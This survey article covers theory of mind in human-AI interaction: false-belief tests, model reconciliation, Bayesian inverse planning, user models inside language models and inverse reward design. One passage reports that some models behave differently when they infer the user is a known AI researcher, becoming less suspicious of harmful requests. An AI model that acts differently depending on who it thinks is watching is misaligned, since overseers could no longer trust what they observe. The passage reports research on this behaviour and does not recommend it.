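# Theory of mind in human-AI interaction: how AI systems model designers, users and other agents, and how differing models are reconciled

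## The parties and their beliefs about one another

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to someone, and so to predict or explain what they do. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) borrowed the term from psychology for a practical problem: people who use an AI system act on beliefs about it, the system's output depends on assumptions about them, and either the beliefs or the assumptions can be wrong.

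For example, a driver using a navigation app may want to reach a hospital across the river and expect to take the bridge and arrive in twelve minutes. The app instead chooses the ring road, which takes twenty. The driver cannot tell why from the route alone. The bridge may be closed without the driver knowing, or other cars may be about to fill it. The app's stored profile may wrongly list the driver as avoiding tolls. The company behind the app may also have set it to save fuel, which the driver never asked for.

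The interaction involves four parties. The *user* gives the system its task or relies on its output. The *system* chooses what to do. The *designer* is whoever built the system, set its objective or shaped the environment it works in. The *other agents* are people and machines whose choices change the result. Most research on explaining AI covers only the user and the system. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) aims to add the designer.

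### False beliefs, and beliefs about beliefs

Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, meaning that an individual "imputes mental states to himself and to others". They called it a "theory" because these states can't be observed directly and can be used to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man failing to reach some bananas, then offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and made all three errors on a problem in which the man had to unload cement blocks from a box.

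Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah understood what the man wanted. They also recognized that she might have chosen what she would have done in his place, without considering what he knew. To distinguish the two explanations, they suggested changing the actor and seeing whether her choices changed. The same doubt applies to any machine that predicts people by assuming they reason as it does.

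A false-belief test is more demanding, because the right answer depends on what someone mistakenly believes. In a story used in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks* (Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge, 2017), Murat puts his chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and his sister Ayla moves it to the toy box. When asked where Murat will look for it, most three-year-olds say the toy box, where the chocolate really is. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children all over the world go from consistently wrong to consistently right on such questions, typically in the preschool years. It also reports that apes' grasp of false beliefs remains doubtful and that claims about infants remain contentious.

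The story extends to a second level if Murat, passing the window, sees Ayla move the chocolate and she does not notice him. Ayla then expects Murat to look in the drawer, because she believes he still thinks the chocolate is there. The chocolate's location is a zero-order question, Murat's belief about it is a first-order question, and Ayla's belief about Murat's belief is a second-order question. In a further variation, the mother finds the chocolate and puts it in the TV stand. Each question then has a different location as its answer, so an experimenter can see which one a child has answered. Arslan and colleagues tried this on 72 children aged five and six, and only 17% of the answers were right. Of the wrong answers, 65% named the place where Murat would really look and 29% the place where the chocolate really was, so the typical mistake was to stop one level short. Adults have limits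 too, and Premack and Woodruff suggested that they become uncomfortable at about four embedded steps.

For the app, "the driver thinks the bridge is open" is a first-order belief, and "the driver thinks the app's map shows the bridge as open" is a second-order one. A driver who has heard about the closure but assumes that the app's data are out of date will distrust its next instruction, even when it is sound. This driver already knows that the bridge is closed, so the useful message is that the app's map includes the closure. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) makes a related argument about robots that try to make their goal clear to an onlooker through their actions: the planner has to judge its plans from the viewpoint of an observer who may be wrong about the planner, and that takes second-order theory of mind.

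### Writing the beliefs down

To compute with such pictures, researchers need a format for them. Much of the work in this field uses the planning model, which Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define in a standard form. The model contains a list of facts that can be true or false, such as "the car is at home" or "the bridge is open". A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment. The model also contains actions, and each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before anyone can take it), effects (facts it makes true and facts it makes false) and a cost. A start state and a goal complete it. If the preconditions of action *a* all hold in state *s*, taking the action leads to the state

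s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

which means: strike out the facts that the action makes false, then put in the ones it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state where the goal holds. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no other valid plan costs less.

Suppose driving to the river takes four minutes, crossing the bridge takes eight, and taking the ring road takes twenty. Crossing has the precondition that the bridge is open. The *system's model*, written M^R (R for robot, though the system need not be one), has the bridge closed in its start state, so the ring road is optimal. The *human's model*, M^H, is what the driver believes the system's model to be. In M^H the bridge is open and the best plan takes twelve minutes, so the driver is puzzled by a route that looks eight minutes too long. Changing a single fact in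 M^H, the bridge's status, removes the discrepancy. Model reconciliation is the process of finding such changes.

M^R and M^H also differ in kind. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that an agent can execute a plan that fits its own model, whereas another party's model of that agent contains only expectations. A plan that fits those expectations may fail in practice, as the driver's twelve-minute plan does at the barrier.

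Notation varies between authors. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) and Caglar and colleagues use M^R and M^H in the sense given here. Sreedharan and colleagues reserve M^H for the human's model of the human's own task and write the human's model of the robot with an extra subscript.

A task whose actions have uncertain effects can be described as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to various next states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A *reward function* assigns each step a number for how good it is. A *policy* gives the action to take in every state, and replaces the plan used when effects are certain. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) extends the comparison of M^R with M^H to this setting. It also points out that giving the user all of M^R is impractical for most realistic tasks because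 the model is too large.

### Who models whom

The *user model* is what the system believes about the user's goals, knowledge and intent. It is easy to confuse with M^H, which is what the user believes about the system. The table sets out the main cases, using the app as the example.

| Whose belief | About what | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The task | M^R | The bridge is closed, so the ring road is best |
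| User | The system | M^H | The app has the bridge open and looks for the fastest way |
| System | The user | User model | This driver wants the hospital and dislikes tolls |
| System | The user's picture of the system | Estimate of M^H | The driver thinks the app has the bridge open |
| System | Other agents | Model of other agents | Most cars will leave the motorway at the next exit |
| Designer | System and users | Designer's expectations | An app that saves minutes will please drivers |
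| User | The designer | (often missing) | The company wants people to arrive quickly |

The beliefs in any row can be wrong. If those in the designer's row are wrong, the system may pursue its stated objective perfectly and still do something nobody wanted, as can happen when rewards are misspecified.

Designers can choose how much a user model contains. Çelikok, Peltola and colleagues (2019) distinguish four levels in *Interactive AI with a Theory of Mind*. At the first, the system has a fixed description of how users behave. At the second, it learns a profile of each user's tastes, as recommendation systems do. At the third, it models the user as someone who plans. At the fourth, the user model also includes the user's own model of the system, representing the user as someone who knows that the system adapts and who plans accordingly.

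They tested the top level on a version of Twenty Questions, in which a program had to find a target word by asking whether other words were relevant to it. One program took each answer as a plain report of relevance. The other assumed that the player was choosing answers to steer its next question. Ten people played both for twenty words each. They did noticeably better with the second program, and the difference became significant after twelve questions. The sample was small and the players had been told to help, but the result gives a concrete reason to model nested beliefs, since a helpful person's answer carries more information if the system allows for what that person was trying to make it do.

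### A formal definition, and what it leaves open

These examples all concern particular tasks. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that researchers had been building partial versions of machine theory of mind without first saying what the problem was. The definition has two layers. The outer one is a process *f* that an observer learns, and which produces a model of whichever agent the observer is looking at:

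f : Agents × Environments → Models

Each model *m* is itself a mapping, from the scene as the observer perceives it to a set of "insights" about the agent:

m : Environments → Insights

Insights can include the agent's intention, most likely next decision or emotional state. In a second version, Cuzzolin separates the agent from the scene. Here *f* takes only a class of agents, as broad as "commuters" or as narrow as one familiar person, and produces a model that takes the current scene as input. Both *f* and the models change as evidence comes in. For the navigation app, *f* might turn "commuters" into a model, which might turn "slowing down before the bridge exit" into "intends to ignore the detour".

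Eight principles accompany the definition. Among other things, the observer should never stop learning, should learn from both watching and interacting, and should be able to handle beliefs about beliefs. When it lacks evidence, it should start by using its own thinking to simulate others, a shortcut that Premack and Woodruff worried the chimpanzee Sarah might be taking. When two interpretations of someone's behaviour compete, it should seek new evidence, for instance by asking.

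The definition is broad enough to cover everything in the table above, but this makes it less specific. It specifies the inputs and outputs but leaves the mathematical form of the insights open. The two mappings don't require the insights to be true, so the principles and testing have to rule out a bad theory of mind. The definition also has no separate place for M^H, which it includes only as another insight about the user.

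The definition also does not imply that the observer has a mind. "Theory of mind" here names a function, and an app that predicts drivers better by tracking their beliefs performs part of that function, whatever else happens inside it. Researchers disagree about whether theory of mind requires more than this. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on the subject, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) describe a "ravine" between scientific and engineering views of theory of mind, and leave open whether its causal basis in living creatures matters for artificial ones.

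Test results do not settle whether language models have a theory of mind. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, scored 93% on false-belief tasks, about the level of a nine-year-old, but that many models later failed when experimenters made trivial changes to the tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a distinction between *literal* theory of mind, which is correctly stating what someone believes or will do, and *functional* theory of mind, which is acting on that understanding. Models did not reliably act on the predictions they stated.

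Games come closer to testing functional theory of mind, because the player has to use the prediction. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models from 2025 play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the employee's expectations. GPT-5 earned about as much as human players did, and it outperformed them in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where it adjusted its depth of reasoning to each opponent. These results are good evidence of functional theory of mind. In the first game, Gemini 2.0 Flash raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4 when the prompt made it predict the employer's move before choosing. However, its predictions were right less often than a coin toss would have been, so accurate prediction does not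 explain the improvement.

### Three parts of transparency

Transparency here means how well a person can predict the system's behaviour, judge its quality, and tell which goals produced it and whose they were. These three abilities are distinct, because an explanation can improve one without changing the others.

Being able to predict a robot's behaviour is different from finding it sensible. In a small example from Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot with an arm sticking out takes a roundabout path across a grid because the arm might hit a wall on the straight path. Once the robot has set off, an observer who does not know about the arm can predict exactly how the path will continue, but still thinks it a poor one. When several equally short paths lead to the goal, each looks sensible to the observer, who cannot predict which one the robot will take.

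To judge quality, the person needs the relevant parts of M^R in a form they can use. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, notes that an explanation in the robot's own terms works only for someone who knows its internal model very well. It may be useless to a non-expert who understands the task differently.

Other authors divide the subject differently. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) has three levels of transparency, at which a system communicates its current condition, its reasoning, or its future plan. Those levels sort messages by content, whereas the three parts above concern what the person can do after receiving a message. None of the levels covers the designer. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute comes closer to covering the designer. It separates "performance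 transparency", about how well a system achieves its objectives where people use it, from "value transparency", about the values its makers built in and the trade-offs they accepted.

The question of whose goals a system serves is the easiest to miss, because a true and complete account of the system can leave it unanswered. Caglar and colleagues give the example of a shopping recommender. Its stated aim is to find products similar to ones the customer already likes, and it may do that, but the designer wants the customer to spend more. An explanation that mentions only the similarity is accurate, but Caglar and colleagues compare its effect to misdirection because it draws attention to the agent and away from the people who set it up. They also cite earlier findings that even simple explanations can lead people to trust a system without good reason and accept its decisions against their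 own interests.

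## How an AI system infers what a user believes and wants

An AI system cannot observe what a user believes or wants, so it has to infer both from what the user does. This is hard because different beliefs and desires can lead to the same action. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks across campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. He probably wanted a book and wrongly thought the library was open. But if he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box. Or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed a book badly enough to try anyway.

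### Planning in reverse

Their method, Bayesian inverse planning, starts from a model of how people plan and runs it backwards. For each combination of a goal and a belief, the system works out how likely a sensible person would be to act as this person did. Bayes' rule then gives

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The last factor is the *prior*, the probability of the combination before the system saw any actions. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the system multiplies the two factors for every combination, then scales the results to add up to one.

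People do not always choose the best option, so the method has to allow for mistakes. It usually does this with a *softmax* rule, which *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) states in terms of costs:

P(action | goal, belief) = exp(−β × cost of action) ÷ sum of exp(−β × cost) over all available actions

An action's cost here is the cost of the best plan that starts with it, given the person's beliefs about the world. When β is high, the person nearly always chooses the action with the lowest cost, and when β is zero, they choose at random.

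Suppose the bridge is closed and the driver from the navigation example turns onto the river road, towards the bridge, instead of the ring road. The app assigns a 90% chance to the hospital as the driver's goal and 10% to a café on the near bank. The radio has announced the closure, so the app assigns a 70% chance that the driver knows about it, whatever the goal. β is 0.25 per minute.

A driver who wants to reach the hospital and thinks the bridge is open expects the river road to take 12 minutes and the ring road 20. The softmax rule gives this driver an 88% chance of taking the river road. A driver who knows the bridge is closed expects the river road to take 28 minutes: four to reach the barrier, four to come back and 20 on the ring road. The chance of taking the river road then falls to 12%. If the river road also saves eight minutes on the way to the café, the chance of taking it there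 is again 88%.

| Goal and belief | Prior | Chance of taking the river road | Product | Probability after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, thinks the bridge is open | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.238 | 59% |
| Hospital, knows it is closed | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.076 | 19% |
| Café, with either belief | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.088 | 22% |

The most likely explanation is now a false belief to which the app had assigned a low probability. The probability of that belief, counting the café-goers who share it, has risen from 30% to 66%.

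An app that reasons only about goals, and assumes the driver has all the information the app has, must explain the turn by the goal alone. It therefore compares 0.9 × 0.12 with 0.1 × 0.88, so the probability of the hospital drops from 90% to 55% and that of the café rises from 10% to 45%. The app might then suggest places to park by the river, when it would be more useful to mention the bridge.

Observing more actions sharpens the estimate. If the driver passes the café without slowing down, and the chances of that are 95%, 12% and 5% for the three rows of the table, the probability of "hospital, thinks the bridge is open" rises to 94%.

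### Does it match how people judge each other?

In the example the driver's belief was simply there. The full model also covers where beliefs come from, using a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only part of the state and has to plan under uncertainty. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the single-action case as

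Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

The formula, read from right to left, describes a person who starts with a belief B₀ and desires D in a situation S. The person sees P from where they stand, updates the belief to B₁, and takes action A.

They tested this on 16 people who watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. In one, the student walks past a Korean food truck, looks behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The model's output matched the viewers' conclusion that he most wanted the Mexican truck, which was not in the scene, and that he had expected to find it behind the building.

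Over 73 such scenes, the model's estimates correlated with people's at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and about zero for beliefs. Another version, in which walking carried no penalty, did little better on beliefs, at 0.10. But a simple formula based on the student's direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) and much worse on desires (0.62).

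The movement formula did worse in a second experiment, in which viewers could not see the food carts and had to infer their positions from the path of someone who could. The formula reached 0.61, compared with 0.91 for the full model.

These results show that the model's judgments match people's, which may themselves be wrong. The choice of scenes also favored the model. Baker and colleagues left out five of the original 78 because no rational plan could explain the student's path, but real users often take such paths.

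*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) makes a similar assessment of inverse planning. Beliefs and desires are explicit variables, so one can change a belief and predict what the person would then do. But someone has to specify the world, the possible goals and the rule for choosing actions by hand, and the inferences can be less accurate when people don't fit those assumptions. If the café had not been on the app's list of goals, the app would have treated every turn towards the river as evidence about the hospital. The main alternative, used for ToMnet in 2018, is to train a neural network on records of behaviour instead of writing the model by hand.

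### How much planning to credit the user with

The four levels of user model proposed by Çelikok and colleagues differ in how much planning the system expects from the user. Inverse planning belongs to level 3. The last column shows how an app at each level might interpret a driver's refusal to take a toll road.

| Level | Assumption about the user | Typical methods | Interpretation of the refusal |
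|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Behaves in a fixed way that the designer specified | Cognitive models built in advance | Drivers generally avoid tolls |
| 2 | Has a profile that the system can learn | Recommendation from similar users' choices | This driver dislikes tolls |
| 3 | Plans, treating the system as something that does not change | Inverse planning; inferring a reward function from behaviour | This driver has time to spare today |
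| 4 | Plans, knowing that the system adapts | Nested models, in which the user model contains a model of the system | This driver wants the app to stop offering toll roads |

Çelikok and colleagues say that the right level depends on the application, so a higher level is not always better. Most working systems are at levels 1 and 2. Level 4 takes a lot of computation because each party's plan contains the other's.

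In Twenty Questions, allowing for the players' strategy helps only if they have a fair idea of how the program picks its questions. If a user misunderstands a level 4 system, it will infer strategy from answers that had none. The accuracy of its user model therefore depends partly on how easy the system is to understand.

### User models inside language models

Language models form models of their users without being told to. Chen, Wu and colleagues found such user models in several chatbots whose internal workings are open to inspection (*What Kind of User Are You?*). Certain directions in the chatbots' *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text, corresponded to guesses about the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status.

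AI systems can also infer who a particular user is. Programming tools such as Claude Code put the user's email address in the text the model reads, and models can recognize some authors by writing style alone. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can behave differently when they infer that the user is a known AI researcher. For instance, they can report less confidence about their own behaviour and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects varied by model and by researcher.

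Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, developed a way to extract and change a model's beliefs about its user. A "belief" here is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers to a question about the user, whether or not it is accurate.

They first elicited these beliefs by asking the model multiple-choice questions after it had processed a conversation. The questions covered 13 attributes of the user, including income, education, emotional state, intent and trust in AI. One offered "good-faith" and "abusive" as descriptions of the user's intent. They recorded the probability of each answer letter, because the model might hedge or refuse in a written reply. A letter's position can affect its probability, so they asked each question in at least four layouts, rotated the options and averaged the results.

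The next step was to squeeze the beliefs into a small vector. They used two copies of the same model and kept the weights of both frozen. The "teacher" copy processes the conversation, and a *read map* A (a matrix) turns its activations **h** at one layer into 128 numbers:

**v** = A**h**

The "student" copy receives only a question about the user and never the conversation. A *write map* B adds the vector to the student's own activations at the same layer:

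**h**′ = **h** + B**v**

Training adjusts only A and B, to bring the student's answer probabilities as close as possible to the beliefs elicited at the start. The student has not seen the conversation, so all its information about this particular user comes from the 128 numbers. The training data was about 50,000 texts, a mix of real chats and prompts written to get around models' safeguards.

Holmov and colleagues tried this on three fairly small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. To test whether a model's beliefs can be read from **v**, they trained simple classifiers on it. Although **v** is 32 times smaller than the full activations, these classifiers scored within 4% of classifiers trained on the full activations.

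To test writing, they subtracted the average vector for one value of an attribute, such as middle income, from the average for another, such as low income, and added the difference to the model's activations through B. On Llama-3.1-8B, this flipped 78% of the model's answers to the new value. Doing the same with the raw activations flipped 21%, and a random vector of equal size flipped 13%. The advantage over raw activations was smaller on OLMo (23%) and Qwen (13%). Qwen's answers also changed easily, with a random vector flipping 27% of them.

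The 78% needs some qualification, because B had been trained to change the answers to exactly this kind of question, which gave it an advantage over the raw activations. Changing one attribute also flipped 37% of answers about the others. There is some evidence that the edits affect open-ended replies too. When the user's inferred income was lowered, a model recommended cheaper travel, but Holmov and colleagues give only examples of such replies, not a success rate. They also found that a model's inference about a user's intent affects whether it refuses a request.

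Many experiments on user models insert an explicit cue about the user and look for its trace in the AI model's activations. In one test on Llama, classifiers trained this way scored 0.99 out of 1 on other explicit cues but only 0.43 on beliefs that the model had formed from ordinary conversation. The model appears to represent what it is told about a user differently from what it infers.

The read map matters most for transparency because it could let an auditor see that a model has judged a user to be poor or hostile, even if its replies never mention it. But the map covers only the attributes the researchers thought to ask about. These 13 attributes are mostly traits and attitudes, and none of them would capture this driver's belief that the bridge is open.

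### Do language models pass the tests?

False-belief tasks test whether a system can recognize that someone holds a mistaken belief. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early results. In 2024, Kosinski found that GPT-4 solved about as many of these tasks as six-year-olds do, and Strachan and colleagues found that it matched humans on them and outperformed humans at understanding irony.

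Some later models have done as well as or better than people on theory-of-mind tests. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a test for the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let what you know affect your prediction of someone who doesn't know it. Human adults show this tendency when they estimate where a person will look for an object that has moved. GPT-5 didn't show it, and assigned nearly 100% probability to the place where the person would believe the object to be. On the false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored 25 percentage points above the human participants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly from them, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 18 points below them.

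The standing objection is that models have seen thousands of false-belief stories and may only be completing a familiar pattern. Ullman strengthened this objection in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one classic story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. When Ullman altered such stories so that the character was no longer mistaken, GPT-3.5 often answered as if nothing had changed. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reviews later stress tests that also attribute success to shortcuts. It also mentions a separate objection, that the tests assume a consistency that language models lack.

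To rule out memorization, Kosinski tested the model on forty new stories written by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis. Other researchers generated stories from causal templates to remove accidental clues. Larger models have also proved more sensitive to what a character is implied to know.

The most convincing reply comes from scoring stories in pairs.

 

*Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models credit on the BigToM test only when they answered correctly for both versions of a story, one where the character's belief is false and one where it is true. A model that always completes the false-belief pattern therefore fails every pair. GPT-4o-mini got 52% of the belief pairs right, and the newer GPT-5-mini got 93.5%. So the objection held for the models Ullman tested but explains much less about recent ones, although a high score still doesn't show how a model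 reaches its answers.

### Knowing what someone believes and using it

A model can correctly identify what a person believes and then fail to apply it. For example, an app might report that a driver hasn't heard about a road closure, yet predict that the driver will take the ring road to avoid it. *SimpleToM* (2024) tested for this with short everyday stories and found a "jarring gap" between models' ability to identify a character's mental state and their ability to apply it.

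Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three small open models on those stories in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so the model scored below chance on behaviour and must have favoured the wrong answer.

They asked whether such a model lacks the ability or merely fails to use it. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Brief extra training on a related question and its answer raised accuracy to only 37.1% on its own, but to 69.7% when combined with the reminder. The model could therefore show much of the ability when given help. Giving it worked examples instead raised its accuracy in predicting behaviour to 66%, but lowered its accuracy in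 judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14%.

Larger models do better on written questions about behaviour (GPT-5-mini got 88% of the BigToM action pairs right), but acting is harder than predicting. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in charge of several agents in a simulated house, where each agent knows different things and can send only a few messages. It keeps only tasks that agents could finish once all private information was shared, so that a failure would point to the handling of knowledge rather than to clumsy movement.

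On the hard half of the tasks, none of seven leading models finished any task on all three attempts, although on average they answered 45% of questions about their partners' knowledge correctly. The gap remains when attempts are counted individually, which is a fairer comparison. GPT-5.4 finished 3.3% of its individual attempts and answered 44.2% of the questions correctly.

On the standard half of the tasks, neither GPT-5.4 nor Gemini-Pro was better at answering questions than at completing tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 17.5% on both measures, and Gemini-Pro completed 39.2% of its attempts but answered 27.5% of the questions correctly. Juneja and colleagues had generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that models had already failed to complete, which builds a gap into the results. Their experiment shows that models can correctly identify what a partner knows and still fail to pass on a vital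 fact. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, and GPT-5's success in the games that Sohail and colleagues ran suggests it may be less common than the hard tasks indicate.

### Training on simulated minds

Ordinary chat records don't contain users' beliefs, so they are poor material for teaching a model to act on those beliefs. Wang and colleagues simulate users instead. Their simulator gives each user a background and a mental state, including values, worries, mood and unresolved goals. The state is updated at every turn and determines what the user writes. An assistant they call the Oracle also has access to the state and takes it into account in its replies.

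They then train an ordinary model, the student, to produce the Oracle's replies from the conversation alone. Several mental states may fit the same conversation, so the student can at best learn the mix of replies the Oracle would give across those states. Like inverse planning, this weighs the possible explanations, but the student never has to write them down, and no one can look up which one its reply reflects.

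The training set had 8,244 examples, made up of dialogues and questions about the simulated users. The table shows the change in percentage points for each model. PrefEval measures whether replies follow preferences the user has expressed. The BigToM columns use the paired scoring.

| Model | PrefEval, written replies | BigToM, beliefs | BigToM, actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +33.4 | +13.0 | +7.5 |
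| Llama-3.1-8B | +40.9 | +24.8 | +17.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +26.6 | −8.2 | −7.0 |

OLMo became much better at giving people what they like but worse at inferring what they believe, so better personalization is not evidence of a better theory of mind. The kind of training example also matters. When Llama was trained only on questions about users, its average on the theory-of-mind tests rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, but its replies followed preferences slightly less well than before.

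The gains are large, but they were measured on benchmarks, not in conversations with real users. Wang and colleagues say that the simulated states are control variables and do not measure anyone's mind. If the simulator misrepresents how people's worries and goals develop, the student learns that error too.

### Keeping the hypotheses in view

Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, takes the opposite approach and makes the system's guesses about the user explicit, so that it can revise and explain them. The system holds a set of hypotheses *m* about the user's beliefs, goals and emotions, each with a degree of confidence. New evidence *E* changes them, and they guide the next action *a*:

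m(t+1) = U(m(t), E(t), s(t))

a(t) = π(m(t), s(t), c(t))

Here *s* is the system's own state, *c* is the context, U is the rule for revising hypotheses, and π is the rule for choosing what to do.

Gena's example is a robot that helps an elderly person with medication. At a routine check-in, the person hesitates and doesn't mention the pills. The robot keeps three explanations open: the person believes they have already taken the pills, has forgotten or is unsure, or is avoiding the subject. A conventional profile might just record "low adherence". The robot then asks tentatively whether they have taken the pills today and uses the answer to update its confidence in each explanation.

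Gena has not yet tested the proposal. The argument for it is that users could see and dispute a wrong hypothesis, which they can't do when the guess exists only in a model's activations. The dangers Gena lists are reading too much into behaviour, invading privacy, and placing too much confidence in the system's inferences. A robot that explains its actions by a wrong hypothesis may sound more convincing than one that gives no reason.

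Gena leaves U and π open. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, fill them in for health counselling, where "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks" may come from someone who is anxious, confident or about to stop. Their system, PUMA, keeps a probability distribution over the user's hidden state and predicts how each possible reply would change that state. It chooses the reply with the lowest score on

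G(reply) = expected remaining uncertainty about the user + expected distance from the preferred outcome

The first term favours replies that encourage the user to say more, and the second favours replies that move the conversation towards a goal. On counselling benchmarks, Luo and colleagues report better long-run outcomes and more reliable estimates of the user's state than other language-model methods achieve. But the formula uses the system's preferred outcome, so the same calculation could steer users towards outcomes they did not choose.

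## How an AI system infers what its designer meant

Someone, usually the designer, has to specify the preferred outcome in a formula like PUMA's. Designers choose an objective based on assumptions about where the system will work and what it can do, and those assumptions can be wrong.

One remedy is for the system to treat the stated objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, much as the navigation app treats a turn as evidence of where the driver is going. To interpret that evidence, the system needs some idea of what the designer was picturing when they stated the objective.

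### Rewards as observations

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and writes a reward function that works well on them. But the robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value and the robot may drive straight into it.

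Alice's test environment contained no lava, so penalizing lava in the reward function would not have changed the behaviour there. The missing penalty is therefore not evidence that she doesn't mind lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with ordinary speech, where "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so, whereas Alice had no such reason to mention lava.

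In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time taken or distance over grass. The designer's true weights are w*, and the weights the designer wrote down are w̃. If φ̃ stands for the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the test environment, then

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β × w*·φ̃)

Designers are thus more likely to write a reward function the better its results are by their own true standards, in the environment they had in mind. As in the softmax rule for users' actions, β sets how reliably they choose well. Bayes' rule turns this around:

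P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β × w*·φ̃) ÷ Z(w*)

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over every reward function the designer could have written instead.

Suppose the designer of a navigation app writes an objective that deducts one point per minute of travel and nothing else. The designer might also want to keep drivers off streets beside schools, with a ten-point penalty for each such street on a route. The app initially assigns this a 20% probability. If the town where the designer tested the objective had no streets beside schools, adding the penalty would not have changed the routes, so the probability stays at 20%.

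Suppose instead that the test town had a school, and that the route past it took 12 minutes while the way round took 15. A designer who cared about schools would lose 22 points with the objective as written and only 15 with a penalty added. With β at 0.5 and only those two objectives to choose from, that designer would leave the penalty out 3% of the time, compared with 82% for a designer who didn't care. Leaving it out therefore lowers the chance that the designer cares from 20% to about 1%, whereas in a test town without a school the chance would stay at 20%.

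The app still has to choose a route despite its uncertainty. Suppose it was tested in the town without school streets and now faces the same two routes in a new city. On average, it loses 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 14 points by driving past the school and 15 by going round it, so an app that maximizes expected reward drives past the school. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the app choose the plan with the best worst-case reward across the reward functions that are still possible. In the worst case, it loses 22 points by driving past the school and 15 by going round, so it goes round.

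Computing Z exactly is usually impractical because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each alternative reward function. One approximation is to infer the reward as if the designer had given β demonstrations of the behaviour φ̃, with a higher β when the designer is assumed to be more skilled.

The researchers tested the method on simulated grids where lava made up 5% of the cells in the new environment and none in the old one. The robot using the method entered lava less often than a robot that took its reward function literally, even when it had no label for lava and had to work from 50 raw numbers per cell. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into a terrain type it already knew. The literal robot could then mistake lava for the target, and the other robot had more trouble inferring what the designer wanted and how uncertain to be about it. The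 researchers drew some of the reward functions at random and chose the others themselves, so the experiments don't test the assumption about how designers make mistakes. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, including things its designer would have loved, such as "a giant pot of gold".

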